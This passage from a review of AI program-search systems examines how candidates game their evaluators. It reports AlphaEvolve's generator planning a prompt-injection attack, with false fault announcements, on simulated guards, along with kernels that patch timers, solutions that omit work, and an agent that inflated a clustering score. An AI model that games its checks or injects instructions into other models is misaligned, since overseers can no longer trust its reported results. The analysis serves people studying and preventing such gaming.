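The generator then wrote down a different plan: attack the simulation instead of playing by the puzzle's rules. It would use what it called prompt injection, meaning text that gets a language model to abandon its instructions and follow new ones. The mildest versions asked the guard for the plain fact, or asked it to reply as though it were the truthful guard, and earned $96 and $98. A later version falsely claimed that the system had a fault, told the guard to drop its role temporarily, and earned $103. A longer, more emphatic version of the same claim earned $110, a perfect score.

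With only 36 games, a difference of a dollar or two means little, but the rise from $83 to a perfect $110 is too large to be luck. Still, the result comes from a single reported run, on a puzzle that the researchers say was not a good one in retrospect.

Before any program cheated, an honest strategy worth $110 scored $83, so the evaluator was already penalizing the right answer. This gave an advantage to any program that could get reliable replies from the guards. If the guards had been reliable, the perfect strategy would have scored the maximum, and no manipulative program could have beaten it. An evaluator that underrates good solutions can therefore push a search towards bad ones, even when an honest solution is easy to find.

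Both cases count as harness exploits because the models that played the oracle and the guards were part of the evaluator, and the candidates got them to break their instructions. No program touched the scoring code or its memory. The written plan also distinguishes the puzzle case from a kernel that passes because it happened to leave some memory unwritten, but whether the plan is evidence of anything like a goal is a separate question.

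### Cases that nobody scored

Sometimes the score and the target differ even when the candidate does not exploit a loophole. For example, the hardest problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. An easy pattern uses 4,048 tiles, but the minimum is 2,112. For any *n* × *n* grid where *n* is a perfect square, as 2025 is, the minimum is *n* + 2√*n* − 3.

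The team prompted AlphaEvolve to find a construction for every grid size *n* but scored programs only on perfect squares. The search found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares but inconsistent on other sizes. Some showed no sign of the principle behind the solution. Only 45 of the sizes from 1 to 2025 are perfect squares, so a program could get a perfect score and still be unreliable on almost all sizes.

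These programs tiled the scored grids correctly, including the one in the original question, so they didn't cheat. The selection process didn't favour good results on other grids, and the instruction in the prompt didn't affect the score. Georgiev and colleagues attribute the outcome to their own choice of tests, and suggest scoring all grid sizes as the next experiment.

A similar gap appeared in a problem about sets of *N* numbers, where the aim was to keep both the number of different sums and the number of different products small. Mathematicians care about how the larger of the two counts grows as *N* increases without limit, and the best known constructions give about *N*^(3/2). AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better, which almost looked like a discovery. The team analysed the construction with help from Google's Deep Think system and concluded that the advantage was an artefact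 of small sizes, even though *N* was over 30,000. The evaluator had measured those sets correctly, but it couldn't test what happens as *N* grows without limit.

### Evolving a safety filter

In the mathematical problems, researchers could usually tell whether a high score was real by using a theorem or looking more closely. In machine learning they rarely have a theorem, so they have to rely on separate test data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine-learning search at Google DeepMind for better *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal state while the model processes a prompt. These probes had to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a known design and looked for one with a lower error, a weighted combination of false alarms and missed attacks.

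The team wanted a probe that works on the prompts real users send, and its data illustrate how poorly a score can measure that. The test data cover nine kinds of error. The validation data, which the researchers used to set the probes' thresholds, cover only two: false alarms on short harmless prompts and missed attacks in short prompts. Long prompts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and attacks generated by an automated adversary appear only in the test data. Training on long prompts would have required far more compute for the AlphaEvolve search. The search also used different weights from the final evaluation because it was run early in the project.

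Several existing probe designs did well on short prompts and badly on long ones. The search nevertheless produced a probe that outperformed the baseline designs, with a probability above 95 per cent when the team repeatedly resampled its data to allow for chance. Kramár and colleagues call this an early positive result. They also found that copies of the same design vary a lot with the random numbers used to start their training. The team reports that picking the best copy helped on the test data as well as the validation data, so at least part of the advantage was real and not a result of selecting on noise.

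The mathematicians caught AlphaEvolve's exploits themselves, whereas outsiders caught the AI CUDA Engineer's. Proofs that cap the possible score helped the mathematicians, and the exploits were blatant. A false gain in the sixth decimal place would have been much harder to spot, so crude exploits are probably overrepresented among the known cases. The last two rows of the table are gaps in testing, included for comparison.

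| Problem | What produced the high score | Type | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of a function with its shifted copy | an irregular function that misled the numerical integration | specification loophole | the team, from impossibly high scores |
| Functions that must stay positive | violations between the points checked | specification loophole | the team, which calls such verifiers leaky |
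| Equidistant vertices of a polygon | points so close together that their distances pass as equal | specification loophole | the team, which then penalized short sides |
| Function-guessing game | questions that made the oracle reveal the function | harness exploit | the team, which then allowed only "yes" or "no" |
| Logic puzzle | false announcements that made the guards drop their roles | harness exploit | the team, which also had the generator's written plan |
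| Sums and products | sets too small to show the long-run growth | untested cases, no trick | the team, with help from Deep Think |
| Olympiad tiling | programs optimal on perfect squares only | untested cases, no trick | the team, which had chosen the tests |

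## Why is so little gaming reported for AlphaDev and FunSearch?

AlphaDev and FunSearch, which Google DeepMind built before AlphaEvolve, also searched hard for high scores. Their main papers describe nothing like the AI CUDA Engineer's fake kernels or the manipulated guards in AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle. This counts against the idea that strong search always leads to gaming. The most likely explanation is that the evaluators for their best-known results checked every case a correct answer has to cover.

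### Sorting as a game

Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, turned the search for a sorting routine into a single-player game for AlphaDev. Each move adds one machine instruction to a program. The basic instructions copy a number, compare two numbers, or copy a number only if the last comparison had a certain result. After each move, the evaluator runs the unfinished program on a set of test lists and rewards correct output and speed. A neural network, trained from scratch on earlier games, picks promising moves and guides a search through the moves that could follow, much as in DeepMind's chess and Go program AlphaZero.

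AlphaDev's main goal was to find faster routines for sorting three, four or five numbers. Programs that sort long lists split them into short pieces and call these routines repeatedly, so even a small speedup adds up.

Five different numbers can be arranged in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders, and a computer can test a sorting program on all of them almost instantly. These tests cover far more than 120 lists. *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024), which addresses the same task, points out that such programs contain no constants and can only compare their inputs with one another. A program therefore makes the same moves on any two lists whose numbers are in the same relative order, such as 900, −4, 17 and 3, 1, 2.

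The tests are complete only because the instruction set is so limited. If a program could write constants, it could pass all 120 tests on the numbers 1 to 5 by always outputting 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

Tests of a sorting program also need to include lists with ties. For example, a routine for two numbers could copy the first to a spare slot if it is smaller than the second, copy the second if it is smaller than the first, and later output the slot's content as the minimum. It would sort 1, 2 and 2, 1 correctly, but given 5, 5 it would copy nothing and output whatever the slot held before. Ullrich and Hack test only lists without ties and argue that this is enough for their instructions. The example routine uses only those instructions, so their argument has a gap, although the three-number program printed in their paper does handle ties. AlphaDev's evaluator included ties, which raises the number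 of tests for five numbers from 120 to 541.

The last column of this table gives the number of instructions AlphaDev saved compared with the best human routine:

| Numbers to sort | Orderings without ties | Orderings with ties | Lists of 0s and 1s | Instructions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 1 (17 instead of 18) |
| 4 | 24 | 75 | 16 | 0 (28 in both) |
| 5 | 120 | 541 | 32 | 4 (42 instead of 46) |
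| 6 | 720 | 4,683 | 64 | 3 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 47,293 | 128 | 2 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 545,835 | 256 | 1 |

Most software can't be checked this way. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

### A shortcut that would have let a false record through

Even for sorting, the full check became too slow for lists of about six or more numbers. The team wanted to use the zero-one principle, a theorem about sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of compare-and-swap steps. It guarantees that a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s will sort any list. For eight numbers, this would cut the number of tests from 545,835 to 256.

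But the principle fails for AlphaDev's programs, which can compare and copy separately. Mankowitz and colleagues show a program with 26 instructions that correctly sorts every list of four 0s and 1s but fails on 4, 3, 2, 1. It is two instructions shorter than the best known routine for four numbers, so an evaluator that tested only 0s and 1s would have scored it as a record.

Such a record probably can't exist. Ullrich and Hack later ran a two-week exhaustive search and found no correct routine for sorting four numbers with fewer than 20 instructions, not counting the eight that load and store the numbers. Adding those eight gives 28, the length of AlphaDev's routine.

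Mankowitz and colleagues kept the shortcut. They proved that it is safe if the conditional copies obey a certain restriction, and then confined the search to programs that obey it. This made the evaluator exact again, but it may have excluded some good programs.

### Shorter is not always faster

The reward depended on speed as well as correctness. For the routines in the table, the evaluator measured speed by counting instructions. To check whether this was a reasonable proxy, the team generated correct programs of different lengths and timed them. For three to seven numbers, the correlation between length and running time was at least 0.98.

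Program length failed as a proxy for running time in routines that accept lists of varying length. These need *branches*, points where the program jumps to different instructions depending on the input. The correlation between length and running time was 0.65 for lists of up to three numbers, −0.02 for up to four, and −0.68 for up to five, so the longer programs in that last sample tended to be faster. Rewarding short programs there could have produced high scores for slow code. The team instead rewarded measured time, using repeated timings on ten machines during training and on a hundred for the final comparison.

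The AlphaDev team also overruled the score when it chose which five-number sorting routine to submit to libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. The record program had 42 instructions, but the team based its submission on one with 43 because the longer program led to faster C++ code. The library's maintainers accepted the routines for three, four and five numbers, the first change to this part of the library in over a decade.

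The AlphaDev team reported time savings of up to 70 per cent for sorting lists of five numbers and about 1.7 per cent for lists of more than 250,000. In the detailed results, sorting the longest lists ranged from 2.8 per cent faster to 1.2 per cent slower, depending on the processor and the type of number.

Much of the 70 per cent speed-up also comes from the slowness of the old library code. AlphaDev saved no instructions on four numbers, yet the new routine for sorting them takes 57 to 75 per cent less time than the old one. The old code compiled to many branches, which are slow when the processor predicts the wrong path. The new code avoids them, which human programmers already knew how to do with sorting networks. As with KernelBench, a large speed-up can come from a slow reference even when the program is correct.

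### What the critics found

The programmer Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, ran the three-number code that DeepMind had published, and it turned 3, 1, 2 into 2, 1, 3. The code works only if the second and third numbers are already in order, which DeepMind hadn't stated. In the library, a comment states this condition and an earlier step puts those two numbers in order. The complete routine therefore sorts correctly, so the omission was a fault in the explanation and not an exploit. Justine also found that a homemade sorting program ran about 7 per cent faster without the small routines.

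Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, disputed a different claim. Mankowitz and colleagues had written that a brute-force search proved no program for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. Neri produced one with 14, which uses a loop, and one with 15, which has no branches but looks up positions in a small table. Both use kinds of instruction or program structure that AlphaDev's fixed sorts did not use. Mankowitz and colleagues stated their claim too broadly, but it may well hold within AlphaDev's rules, since Ullrich and Hack get the same minimum once loading and storing are included.

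Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and in his benchmarks AlphaDev's routine took 6 to 29 per cent longer. So the shortest program was not the fastest, even though length, the proxy, correlated almost perfectly with running time across a sample of programs. Neither critic reports an input that AlphaDev's complete routine sorts wrongly.

### Cap sets and full bins

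FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of lists of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position, where sums wrap around at 3. For example, (0,1), (1,1) and (2,1) can't all belong to the same cap set, because both positions add up to 3, which counts as 0. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be, and the exact answer is known only up to *n* = 6.

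*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain et al., 2023) reports a cap set with 512 members for *n* = 8, larger than any known before. Anyone can check it completely with a program that goes through all 130,816 pairs of members. Each pair determines the one list that would complete a forbidden triple, and the program checks whether that list is in the set. The score is the size of the set, which is also what the mathematicians want to maximize.

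FunSearch was even less able to produce an invalid cap set than this check suggests. The language model wrote only a function that gives each list a priority. Fixed code then went through the lists in order of priority and added each one to the set if it did not break the rule. A bad priority function could therefore make the cap set small but not invalid. Only 4 of 140 runs reached 512, and the rest ended with lower scores.

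FunSearch also improved a lower bound on how fast cap sets can grow as *n* increases without limit. No computer can test such growth directly, and AlphaEvolve's sums-and-products search went wrong on a question of this kind. But mathematicians had already proved that certain finite collections can be used to build large cap sets in higher dimensions, so FunSearch's evaluator only had to check a finite collection. FunSearch found one with 237,984 members, which by the theorem raised the lower bound on the growth rate from 2.2180 to 2.2202.

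Bin packing is different because a rule can overfit. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the rule must place each in a bin immediately, using as few bins as possible. FunSearch evolved such rules by scoring them on a sample of generated item lists. An overfitted rule would suit those lists by accident and do badly on others.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore tested the rules on separate lists. On the four standard test sets, the usual "best fit" rule needed 4.9 to 6.1 per cent more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 2.5 to 5.3 per cent for FunSearch's rule. The advantage of FunSearch's rule grew on lists longer than those used in the search, so the rule was not merely fitted to its examples. But the team evolved separate rules for items whose sizes follow a different statistical pattern, so the tests provide little evidence of how a rule performs when the mix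 of item sizes changes.

In a similar case, the AlphaDev team used the system to speed up a routine that decodes numbers in Google's data format. They judged correctness on 80 inputs meant to cover common uses, out of about a trillion possible five-byte inputs. The result ran roughly three times as fast as the human version, and the paper mentions no exploit. Incomplete tests make gaming possible, but a search may find a legitimate improvement before it finds an exploit.

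### Proof by algebra

AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication result needs no test matrices at all. A smaller problem shows why. Multiplying two complex numbers, *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di*, normally takes four multiplications: *ac*, *bd*, *ad* and *bc*. The last two are needed only as a sum, and

*ad* + *bc* = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) − *ac* − *bd*,

so three multiplications are enough. Expanding the brackets once proves this for all numbers.

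The 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices works the same way on a larger scale. Its 48 terms have to reproduce an array of 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 numbers, and an exact match proves the method correct for every pair of matrices.

If the goal is speed, the evaluator is still an imperfect measure. It counts multiplications, but a computer also spends time on additions and moving data, so a method with fewer multiplications can be slower.

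### Other explanations

AlphaEvolve gamed other evaluators, so its work on matrix multiplication is a useful comparison. The system was broadly the same, but the check covered the whole condition a solution had to meet. Ullrich and Hack changed the check more directly. They used a constraint solver, a program that looks for any solution to a list of conditions, to search for a routine that sorts four numbers. When the routine had to handle all 24 orderings, the solver found nothing in a week. When the routine had to handle only some of them, the solver produced a program in 23 minutes, but every program it returned before the time limit was wrong.

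That result also weakens the suggestion that AlphaDev and FunSearch were too primitive to cheat. The solver had no language model and no understanding of tests, and the evolved program that returned an empty list came from random variation. AlphaDev considered up to 12 million programs for a task, and a version based on random changes considered up to 31 trillion, so either could have found a fault in the evaluator by chance, without understanding it.

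Weaker generators could still explain why some kinds of exploit are missing. AlphaDev's network was trained only on its game. FunSearch used Codey, an older Google model, and FunSearch's developers believe the model made little use of information about the problem. Neither model was likely to write a false system announcement to trick another model, as AlphaEvolve's generator did.

Limited access to the scoring code probably mattered too. AlphaDev's sorting programs had no instruction for changing a clock or looking up the expected answers, and FunSearch's candidates filled in one function inside fixed code. These limits help explain the absence of harness exploits, but not the absence of specification loopholes, since the solver's wrong programs didn't need access to the scoring code. The two explanations also overlap, because AlphaDev's 541 tests would not have been complete if its programs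 could do more.

The teams may have found exploits, fixed them and never written about them, and this explanation is the hardest to rule out. Mankowitz and colleagues do not say whether a person or a search produced the 26-instruction program that passes every test with 0s and 1s. If a search did, the program is an exploit that the paper presents as a counterexample in a proof. Ullrich and Hack note that AlphaDev's code is not public, so outsiders can't rerun the search and look at its rejected programs.

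The lack of reports hardly matters for the published sorting routines and cap sets, because anyone can check them in full and someone would have found a fake. It is weak evidence that no gaming took place in everything else the searches tried. To use made-up numbers, if there was a 50 per cent chance of some gaming during development, and a team would mention it in its paper one time in five, then a paper that mentioned none would lower the probability only from 50 to 44 per cent.

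## Why would more search find more evaluator faults?

Most evaluators have some fault that a candidate could exploit, and a long search will probably hit it even if each candidate is very unlikely to. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 contains an exploit. If the candidates are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates contains it is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*.

If each candidate independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploiting a fault, the chance of finding at least one exploit is about 1 per cent with a thousand candidates, 63 per cent with 100,000, and 99.995 per cent with a million. A team that tests its evaluator on a thousand candidates and finds no exploit has therefore learned little about what will happen with a million. Some real exploits are far more common. At the 14.5 per cent rate that *SOL-ExecBench* reported for its kernel submissions, fifteen candidates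 would be enough for a 90 per cent chance of at least one exploit.

The formula gives the probability that the search finds an exploit, but the damage depends on how the exploit's score compares with those of legitimate candidates.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it for control purposes. In program search, the regularity is that better programs get higher scores, and the pressure comes from the search. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such a collapse.

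The *regressional* form is selection noise, like the lucky timing that earned a sorting routine a score of 1.06.

In the *extremal* form, very high scores come from unusual candidates, where the usual relationship between score and target no longer holds. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an automated research agent that had to arrange items in a hierarchy of clusters. One of the agent's scores measured coherence, roughly how well the members of a cluster belong together. The agent raised this score by making more and smaller clusters, until the deeper levels consisted of single items. Single-item clusters are perfectly coherent, but the resulting hierarchy was unusable.

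In the *causal* form, somebody raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which doesn't help them learn. Similarly, a kernel that patches the timer raises its measured speed-up without running any faster.

The *adversarial* form needs another agent with its own goals, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The closest case so far is AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle, in which the generator wrote down a plan to attack the simulated guards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) could still set this form aside because the models in its experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies.

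These categories overlap. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, for instance, the person using the measure does the causal tampering, whereas in program search a candidate does it. The effect of more search depends most on whether the error is ordinary noise or rare and enormous.

### When the error is only noise

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because value and error have the same distribution, the best guess for a candidate that scores 6 is a value of 3 and an error of 3. On average, half of the winner's score is error, however long the search runs.

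But the winner's true value still rises with more search. The best of a thousand candidates has an average score of 4.58 and an average true value of 2.29. For the best of a million, those averages are 6.88 and 3.44. The gap between score and true value grows by half, but the longer search still finds a better program, so a growing gap is not in itself a sign of harm.

The most valuable of a million candidates is worth 4.86 on average, but noise usually keeps the search from picking it. With a noisier evaluator, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3, value makes up only a tenth of the winning score, and the highest-scoring of a million candidates is worth 1.54. That is still more than the 1.03 for the highest-scoring of a thousand.

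Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is easy to correct for. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with agents that are part of their environment, suggests that Bayesian reasoning is enough. In the example with equal errors, this means halving the score.

### When an exploit wins

With the exploit from the first calculation added, one candidate in 100,000 scores 100 whatever its true value. A legitimate candidate would have to score 71 standard deviations above the mean to match it, so the exploit wins whenever it appears. The winner is then worth 0 on average, the same as a candidate picked at random, because the exploit is unrelated to the candidate's value.

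| Candidates tried | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's true value without the exploit | Winner's true value with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.29 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 2.72 | 2.46 |
| 100,000 | 63.2% | 3.10 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% | 3.44 | 0.00 |

With the exploit, the expected value peaks at about 2.5 after roughly 7,000 candidates and then falls, while the reported score, which is all the team sees, keeps rising.

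In real program search, a return to the average would usually leave the team with a worse program than it started with, because the search begins with a working program and many of the edits a language model proposes don't run.

The collapse depends on the exploit overwriting the score. If each exploit instead added 100 to its candidate's ordinary score, the search would pick the highest-scoring of the roughly ten exploits in a million candidates, and that winner would be worth about 1. With more search, the winner's value would slowly rise again, because the search would be choosing among candidates that all have the exploit and differ only in value and noise. With additive exploits, the collapse lasts only if a longer search keeps finding bigger ones.

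### Heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result of this kind. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of an error larger than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Personal fortunes are distributed like this, and heights are not. Their theorem concerns a search that keeps only candidates above some score. As that threshold rises without limit, the average value of the surviving candidates falls back to the average over all candidates. It requires four assumptions:

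- The score is the sum of value and error, and the two are independent.
- The value has a finite mean.
- The error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense: if two errors add up to a huge total, one of them almost always supplies nearly all of it.
- Huge values are much rarer than equally huge errors, and the difference grows faster than the threshold itself.

Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error, and the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*². To score at least 100, an average candidate with a value of 0 needs an error of at least 100, and a candidate with a value of 2 needs an error of at least 98. The better candidate is about 4 per cent more likely to reach that score, so a very high score is almost no evidence of value. If the errors instead follow a standard bell curve and the target is 6, the better candidate needs an error of at least 4 rather than 6, which makes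 it about 32,000 times more likely to reach the target.

A companion theorem covers errors whose tails are lighter than any exponential, as in a bell curve. If these errors are independent of value, and value has no upper limit, the average value of the survivors rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail. It separates a weak Goodhart's law, in which over-optimizing is useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm.

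Independence is the least realistic of these assumptions, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They describe an evaluator that scores very good and very bad candidates exactly and makes errors only on mediocre ones, those worth between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre candidates with large positive errors. Raising the threshold therefore cannot lift the passing candidates' average value above 1.

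Nobody seems to have measured the tail for the evaluators used in program search. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, neural networks that grade a language model's answers, and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed. Program evaluators can produce far more extreme scores. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, the task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Real solutions reached about 2.636, while exploits scored more than 10 billion. A heavy tail would produce such a case, but one case doesn't establish the shape of the distribution. The theorem also describes a limit that no actual search reaches.

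### Exploits as parents

The calculations so far treat candidates as independent, but in an evolutionary search each candidate starts from an earlier one. This makes exploits easier to find and more common once found.

Suppose an exploit needs three changes to the code, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given try. Independent sampling would produce all three together about once in a million tries. But if each change raises the score a little, the loop keeps the partial exploit and builds on it, so it needs only about 100 tries per change, or 300 in total. AlphaEvolve's attack on the guards developed in steps like these, with each bolder wording scoring higher than the last.

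Once an exploit has the top score, the loop keeps choosing it as a parent. The system in the circle-packing study divided its population into five "islands" of at most five programs each, a common way to keep several lines of search going at once. It drew 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth by score. On a full island, the top fifth is a single program, so an exploit in that position would be the parent of about 70 per cent of new candidates there. After every 50 candidates, the system copied the best programs to neighbouring islands, which would spread the exploit around the ring of islands.

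The paper's results are less dramatic than its warning that such a search becomes meaningless. In the runs with the stronger model and no check for exploits, false scores above 10 billion entered the population. The best valid solution from those runs still reached 2.63599, which equalled the best result with the check on. There were only two runs per setting, and the good solutions may have appeared before the exploits did. Still, an exploit at the top of the ranking evidently doesn't prevent a search from finding good programs, though the team has to look further down the ranking for them.

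### What forty runs turned up

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much the results of evolutionary search depend on the amount of search. They tested three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five benchmark tasks with the same language model. For each method and task, they did 40 independent runs of 200 candidates each. From the logs, they calculated what a team would have reported on average after fewer or shorter runs.

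The ranking of the methods changed with the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data cheaply to many destinations, EvoX ranked last on average if a team made one run, and first if the team kept the best of forty. Papers in the field usually report one run, and at most about three, so a method's apparent advantage may depend on how much search the researchers did.

The largest gain was false. In the transaction-scheduling task, a program puts 100 database transactions in order so that they finish as soon as possible, and it does this for three workloads. The evaluator checked that the returned list was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that every transaction was there. At forty runs, the best programs were these:

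| Method | Score | Transactions scheduled, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 255 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 |

The more work a program left out, the higher it ranked.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version. A team that made one run would have had a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and a team that made three would have had about a 15 per cent chance. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run longer searches, because longer searches also test the evaluator and a small search would have missed the fault.

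The exploit also distorts the average score for a single run. AdaEvolve also has the highest average there, at 4,766 against 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve, but its figure includes the two exploiting runs. If both scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution with a simple alternative, independent sampling, in which the model writes thousands of programs from the task description alone and the team keeps the best. The same team then audited the winning programs by rerunning them. Before the audit, the best score on transaction scheduling from AdaEvolve, an evolutionary method, was 5.06 times the best from independent sampling. With the exploits removed, the ratio fell to 1.02.

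An exploit can also spread widely within a run. In the worst logged run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Cloudcast had a different fault. Its simulator calculated a plan's cost from prices the program itself supplied, so the program could understate them.

Some of the gains from evolution were real. It beat independent sampling by 23 to 28 per cent on the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. In the other 12 combinations of method and task, the advantage was 5 per cent or less with equal budgets of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. Equal budgets matter because an evolutionary candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, mostly because its prompt includes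 earlier programs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to evolution because it stopped about a fifth of the way through the logged search, when evolution was still improving and sampling had nearly levelled off. With another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's average advantage on the three systems tasks was 30 per cent.

### Sampling until something passes

Independent sampling doesn't build new solutions from earlier ones, so an exploit can't spread from one to the next, but it has a different limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied the simplest version in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), in which a model keeps writing solutions until one passes a set of tests.

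Suppose each attempt at a task has a 10 per cent chance of being correct and a 5 per cent chance of being wrong but passing anyway. After 50 attempts, the model will almost certainly have a solution that passes. The chance that this solution is correct is 10/(10 + 5), or two thirds. More attempts make it more likely that something passes, but the chance that a passing solution is correct is still two thirds after 5 attempts or 5,000.

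When tasks differ in difficulty, more attempts increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has a 90 per cent chance of producing a correct solution and a 1 per cent chance of producing a wrong one that passes. For the other half, which are hard, those chances are 1 and 4 per cent. After one attempt per task, about 5 per cent of accepted answers are wrong, because nearly all accepted answers are for easy tasks. With unlimited attempts, every hard task also gets an accepted answer, and four fifths of those are wrong, which raises the overall share of wrong answers to about 40 per cent.

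Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted solutions that passed its original tests, then checked them against a much larger hidden set. They also calculated that if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, none of the four models should make more than five attempts per task, even if computing were free. The error rate grew much faster for some models than for others, for reasons they couldn't identify.

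Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Even with unlimited attempts, a weak model often can't match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy. In this setting, the evaluator's faults matter less with a more capable generator, but more as the same generator makes more attempts.

The false passes that Stroebl and colleagues read were mostly ordinary mistakes, such as a program that turned decimals into whole numbers, which passed because the visible tests contained only whole numbers. The tests give every passing program the same score, so a more extreme fake gains nothing. Accuracy therefore reaches a ceiling here and doesn't have to fall to that of a random candidate. A speed-up score has no maximum, so one extreme fake can outrank every real improvement.

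### Where the mathematics does not apply

If an evaluator is exact, no amount of search will find an exploit. The follow-up study by Oved and colleagues included two tasks whose evaluators check the program's whole output, circle packing and Heilbronn. Across 120 runs on each, no winning program turned out to be invalid. The circle-packing study with the 10-billion scores used the same kind of problem, but its coding agents had access to a workspace that also contained the evaluation code. Its paper doesn't explain how the exploits worked, but the contrast suggests that even when a problem's answer is easy to check, the team has to build and isolate the check properly.

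An evaluator can also be slightly wrong everywhere without creating a serious problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the score of every candidate the search could pick is within ε of its true value, and the winner is the candidate with the highest score. The best candidate's value is at most its score plus ε. That score can't exceed the winner's score, which is at most the winner's value plus ε. So the winner is worth at most 2ε less than the best candidate. If scores are always accurate to within 0.02, for example, the difference is at most 0.04, however hard the search optimizes.

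The bound has to hold for every candidate the search could reach, including strange ones nobody has looked at. Finding that the evaluator makes only small errors on a thousand typical programs doesn't establish this. In the example with the score of 100, the errors are bounded, but ε is about 100, so the guarantee is worthless.

A limit on the score can still allow large errors. A cap of 10 would change little in that example, since legitimate candidates almost never score that high and the exploit would still win. A cap of 3 would help, because about 1.7 per cent of legitimate candidates reach it and would vastly outnumber the exploits among the tied winners. But a winner picked at random from that tie would be worth about 1.75, compared with 3.44 for the top scorer among a million candidates under an evaluator without the exploit.

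Finally, the first formula assumes the generator sometimes proposes the exploit. If the chance is one in a trillion instead of one in 100,000, a million candidates will almost certainly not include it. When Oved and colleagues repeated the transaction-scheduling experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the evaluator had the same fault, but all 118 winning programs they audited scheduled every transaction. In the circle-packing study, a smaller model also produced no detected exploits. A team that switches generators can't assume the old rate still applies, even if it keeps the same evaluator.

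## Does repairing the evaluator stop the gaming?

When a search exploits its evaluator, the team usually repairs the evaluator and runs the search again. People disagree about how much this helps.

On one view, gaming is a testing fault that engineering can remove. In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply program search to computer-systems problems such as scheduling, and treat reward hacking as one of several common failures that better tests can prevent. Brooker (2025), in a blog post about their paper, writes that reward hacking and overfitting are familiar to anyone who has built AI systems, and that systems researchers have overfitted to benchmarks for decades. He tells software engineers that testing will be the most important thing.

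On the other view, each repair only moves the search to the next loophole, as writers on AI safety had predicted.

### Eleven mathematicians and 2,300 experiments

Bäuerle and colleagues watched people make such repairs on their own research problems. The team spent nine months developing a web interface for AlphaEvolve with users inside Google, then gave it to eleven outside mathematicians for three months. These were faculty members and senior researchers at universities in the US and Europe, and some rarely write code. After a 45-minute introduction, they could run whatever experiments they liked, and they ran more than 2,300 in combinatorics, geometry and probability, an average of about 210 each.

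Participants shared a chat channel with the developers. After three or four weeks, the researchers interviewed the participants for up to an hour. Two researchers then separately labelled recurring patterns in the transcripts and chat messages, and resolved their disagreements.

Before a long run, the interface let users test their set-up on a small scale, and a *critique agent* checked it for weaknesses. This agent was a language model whose prompt listed exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen.

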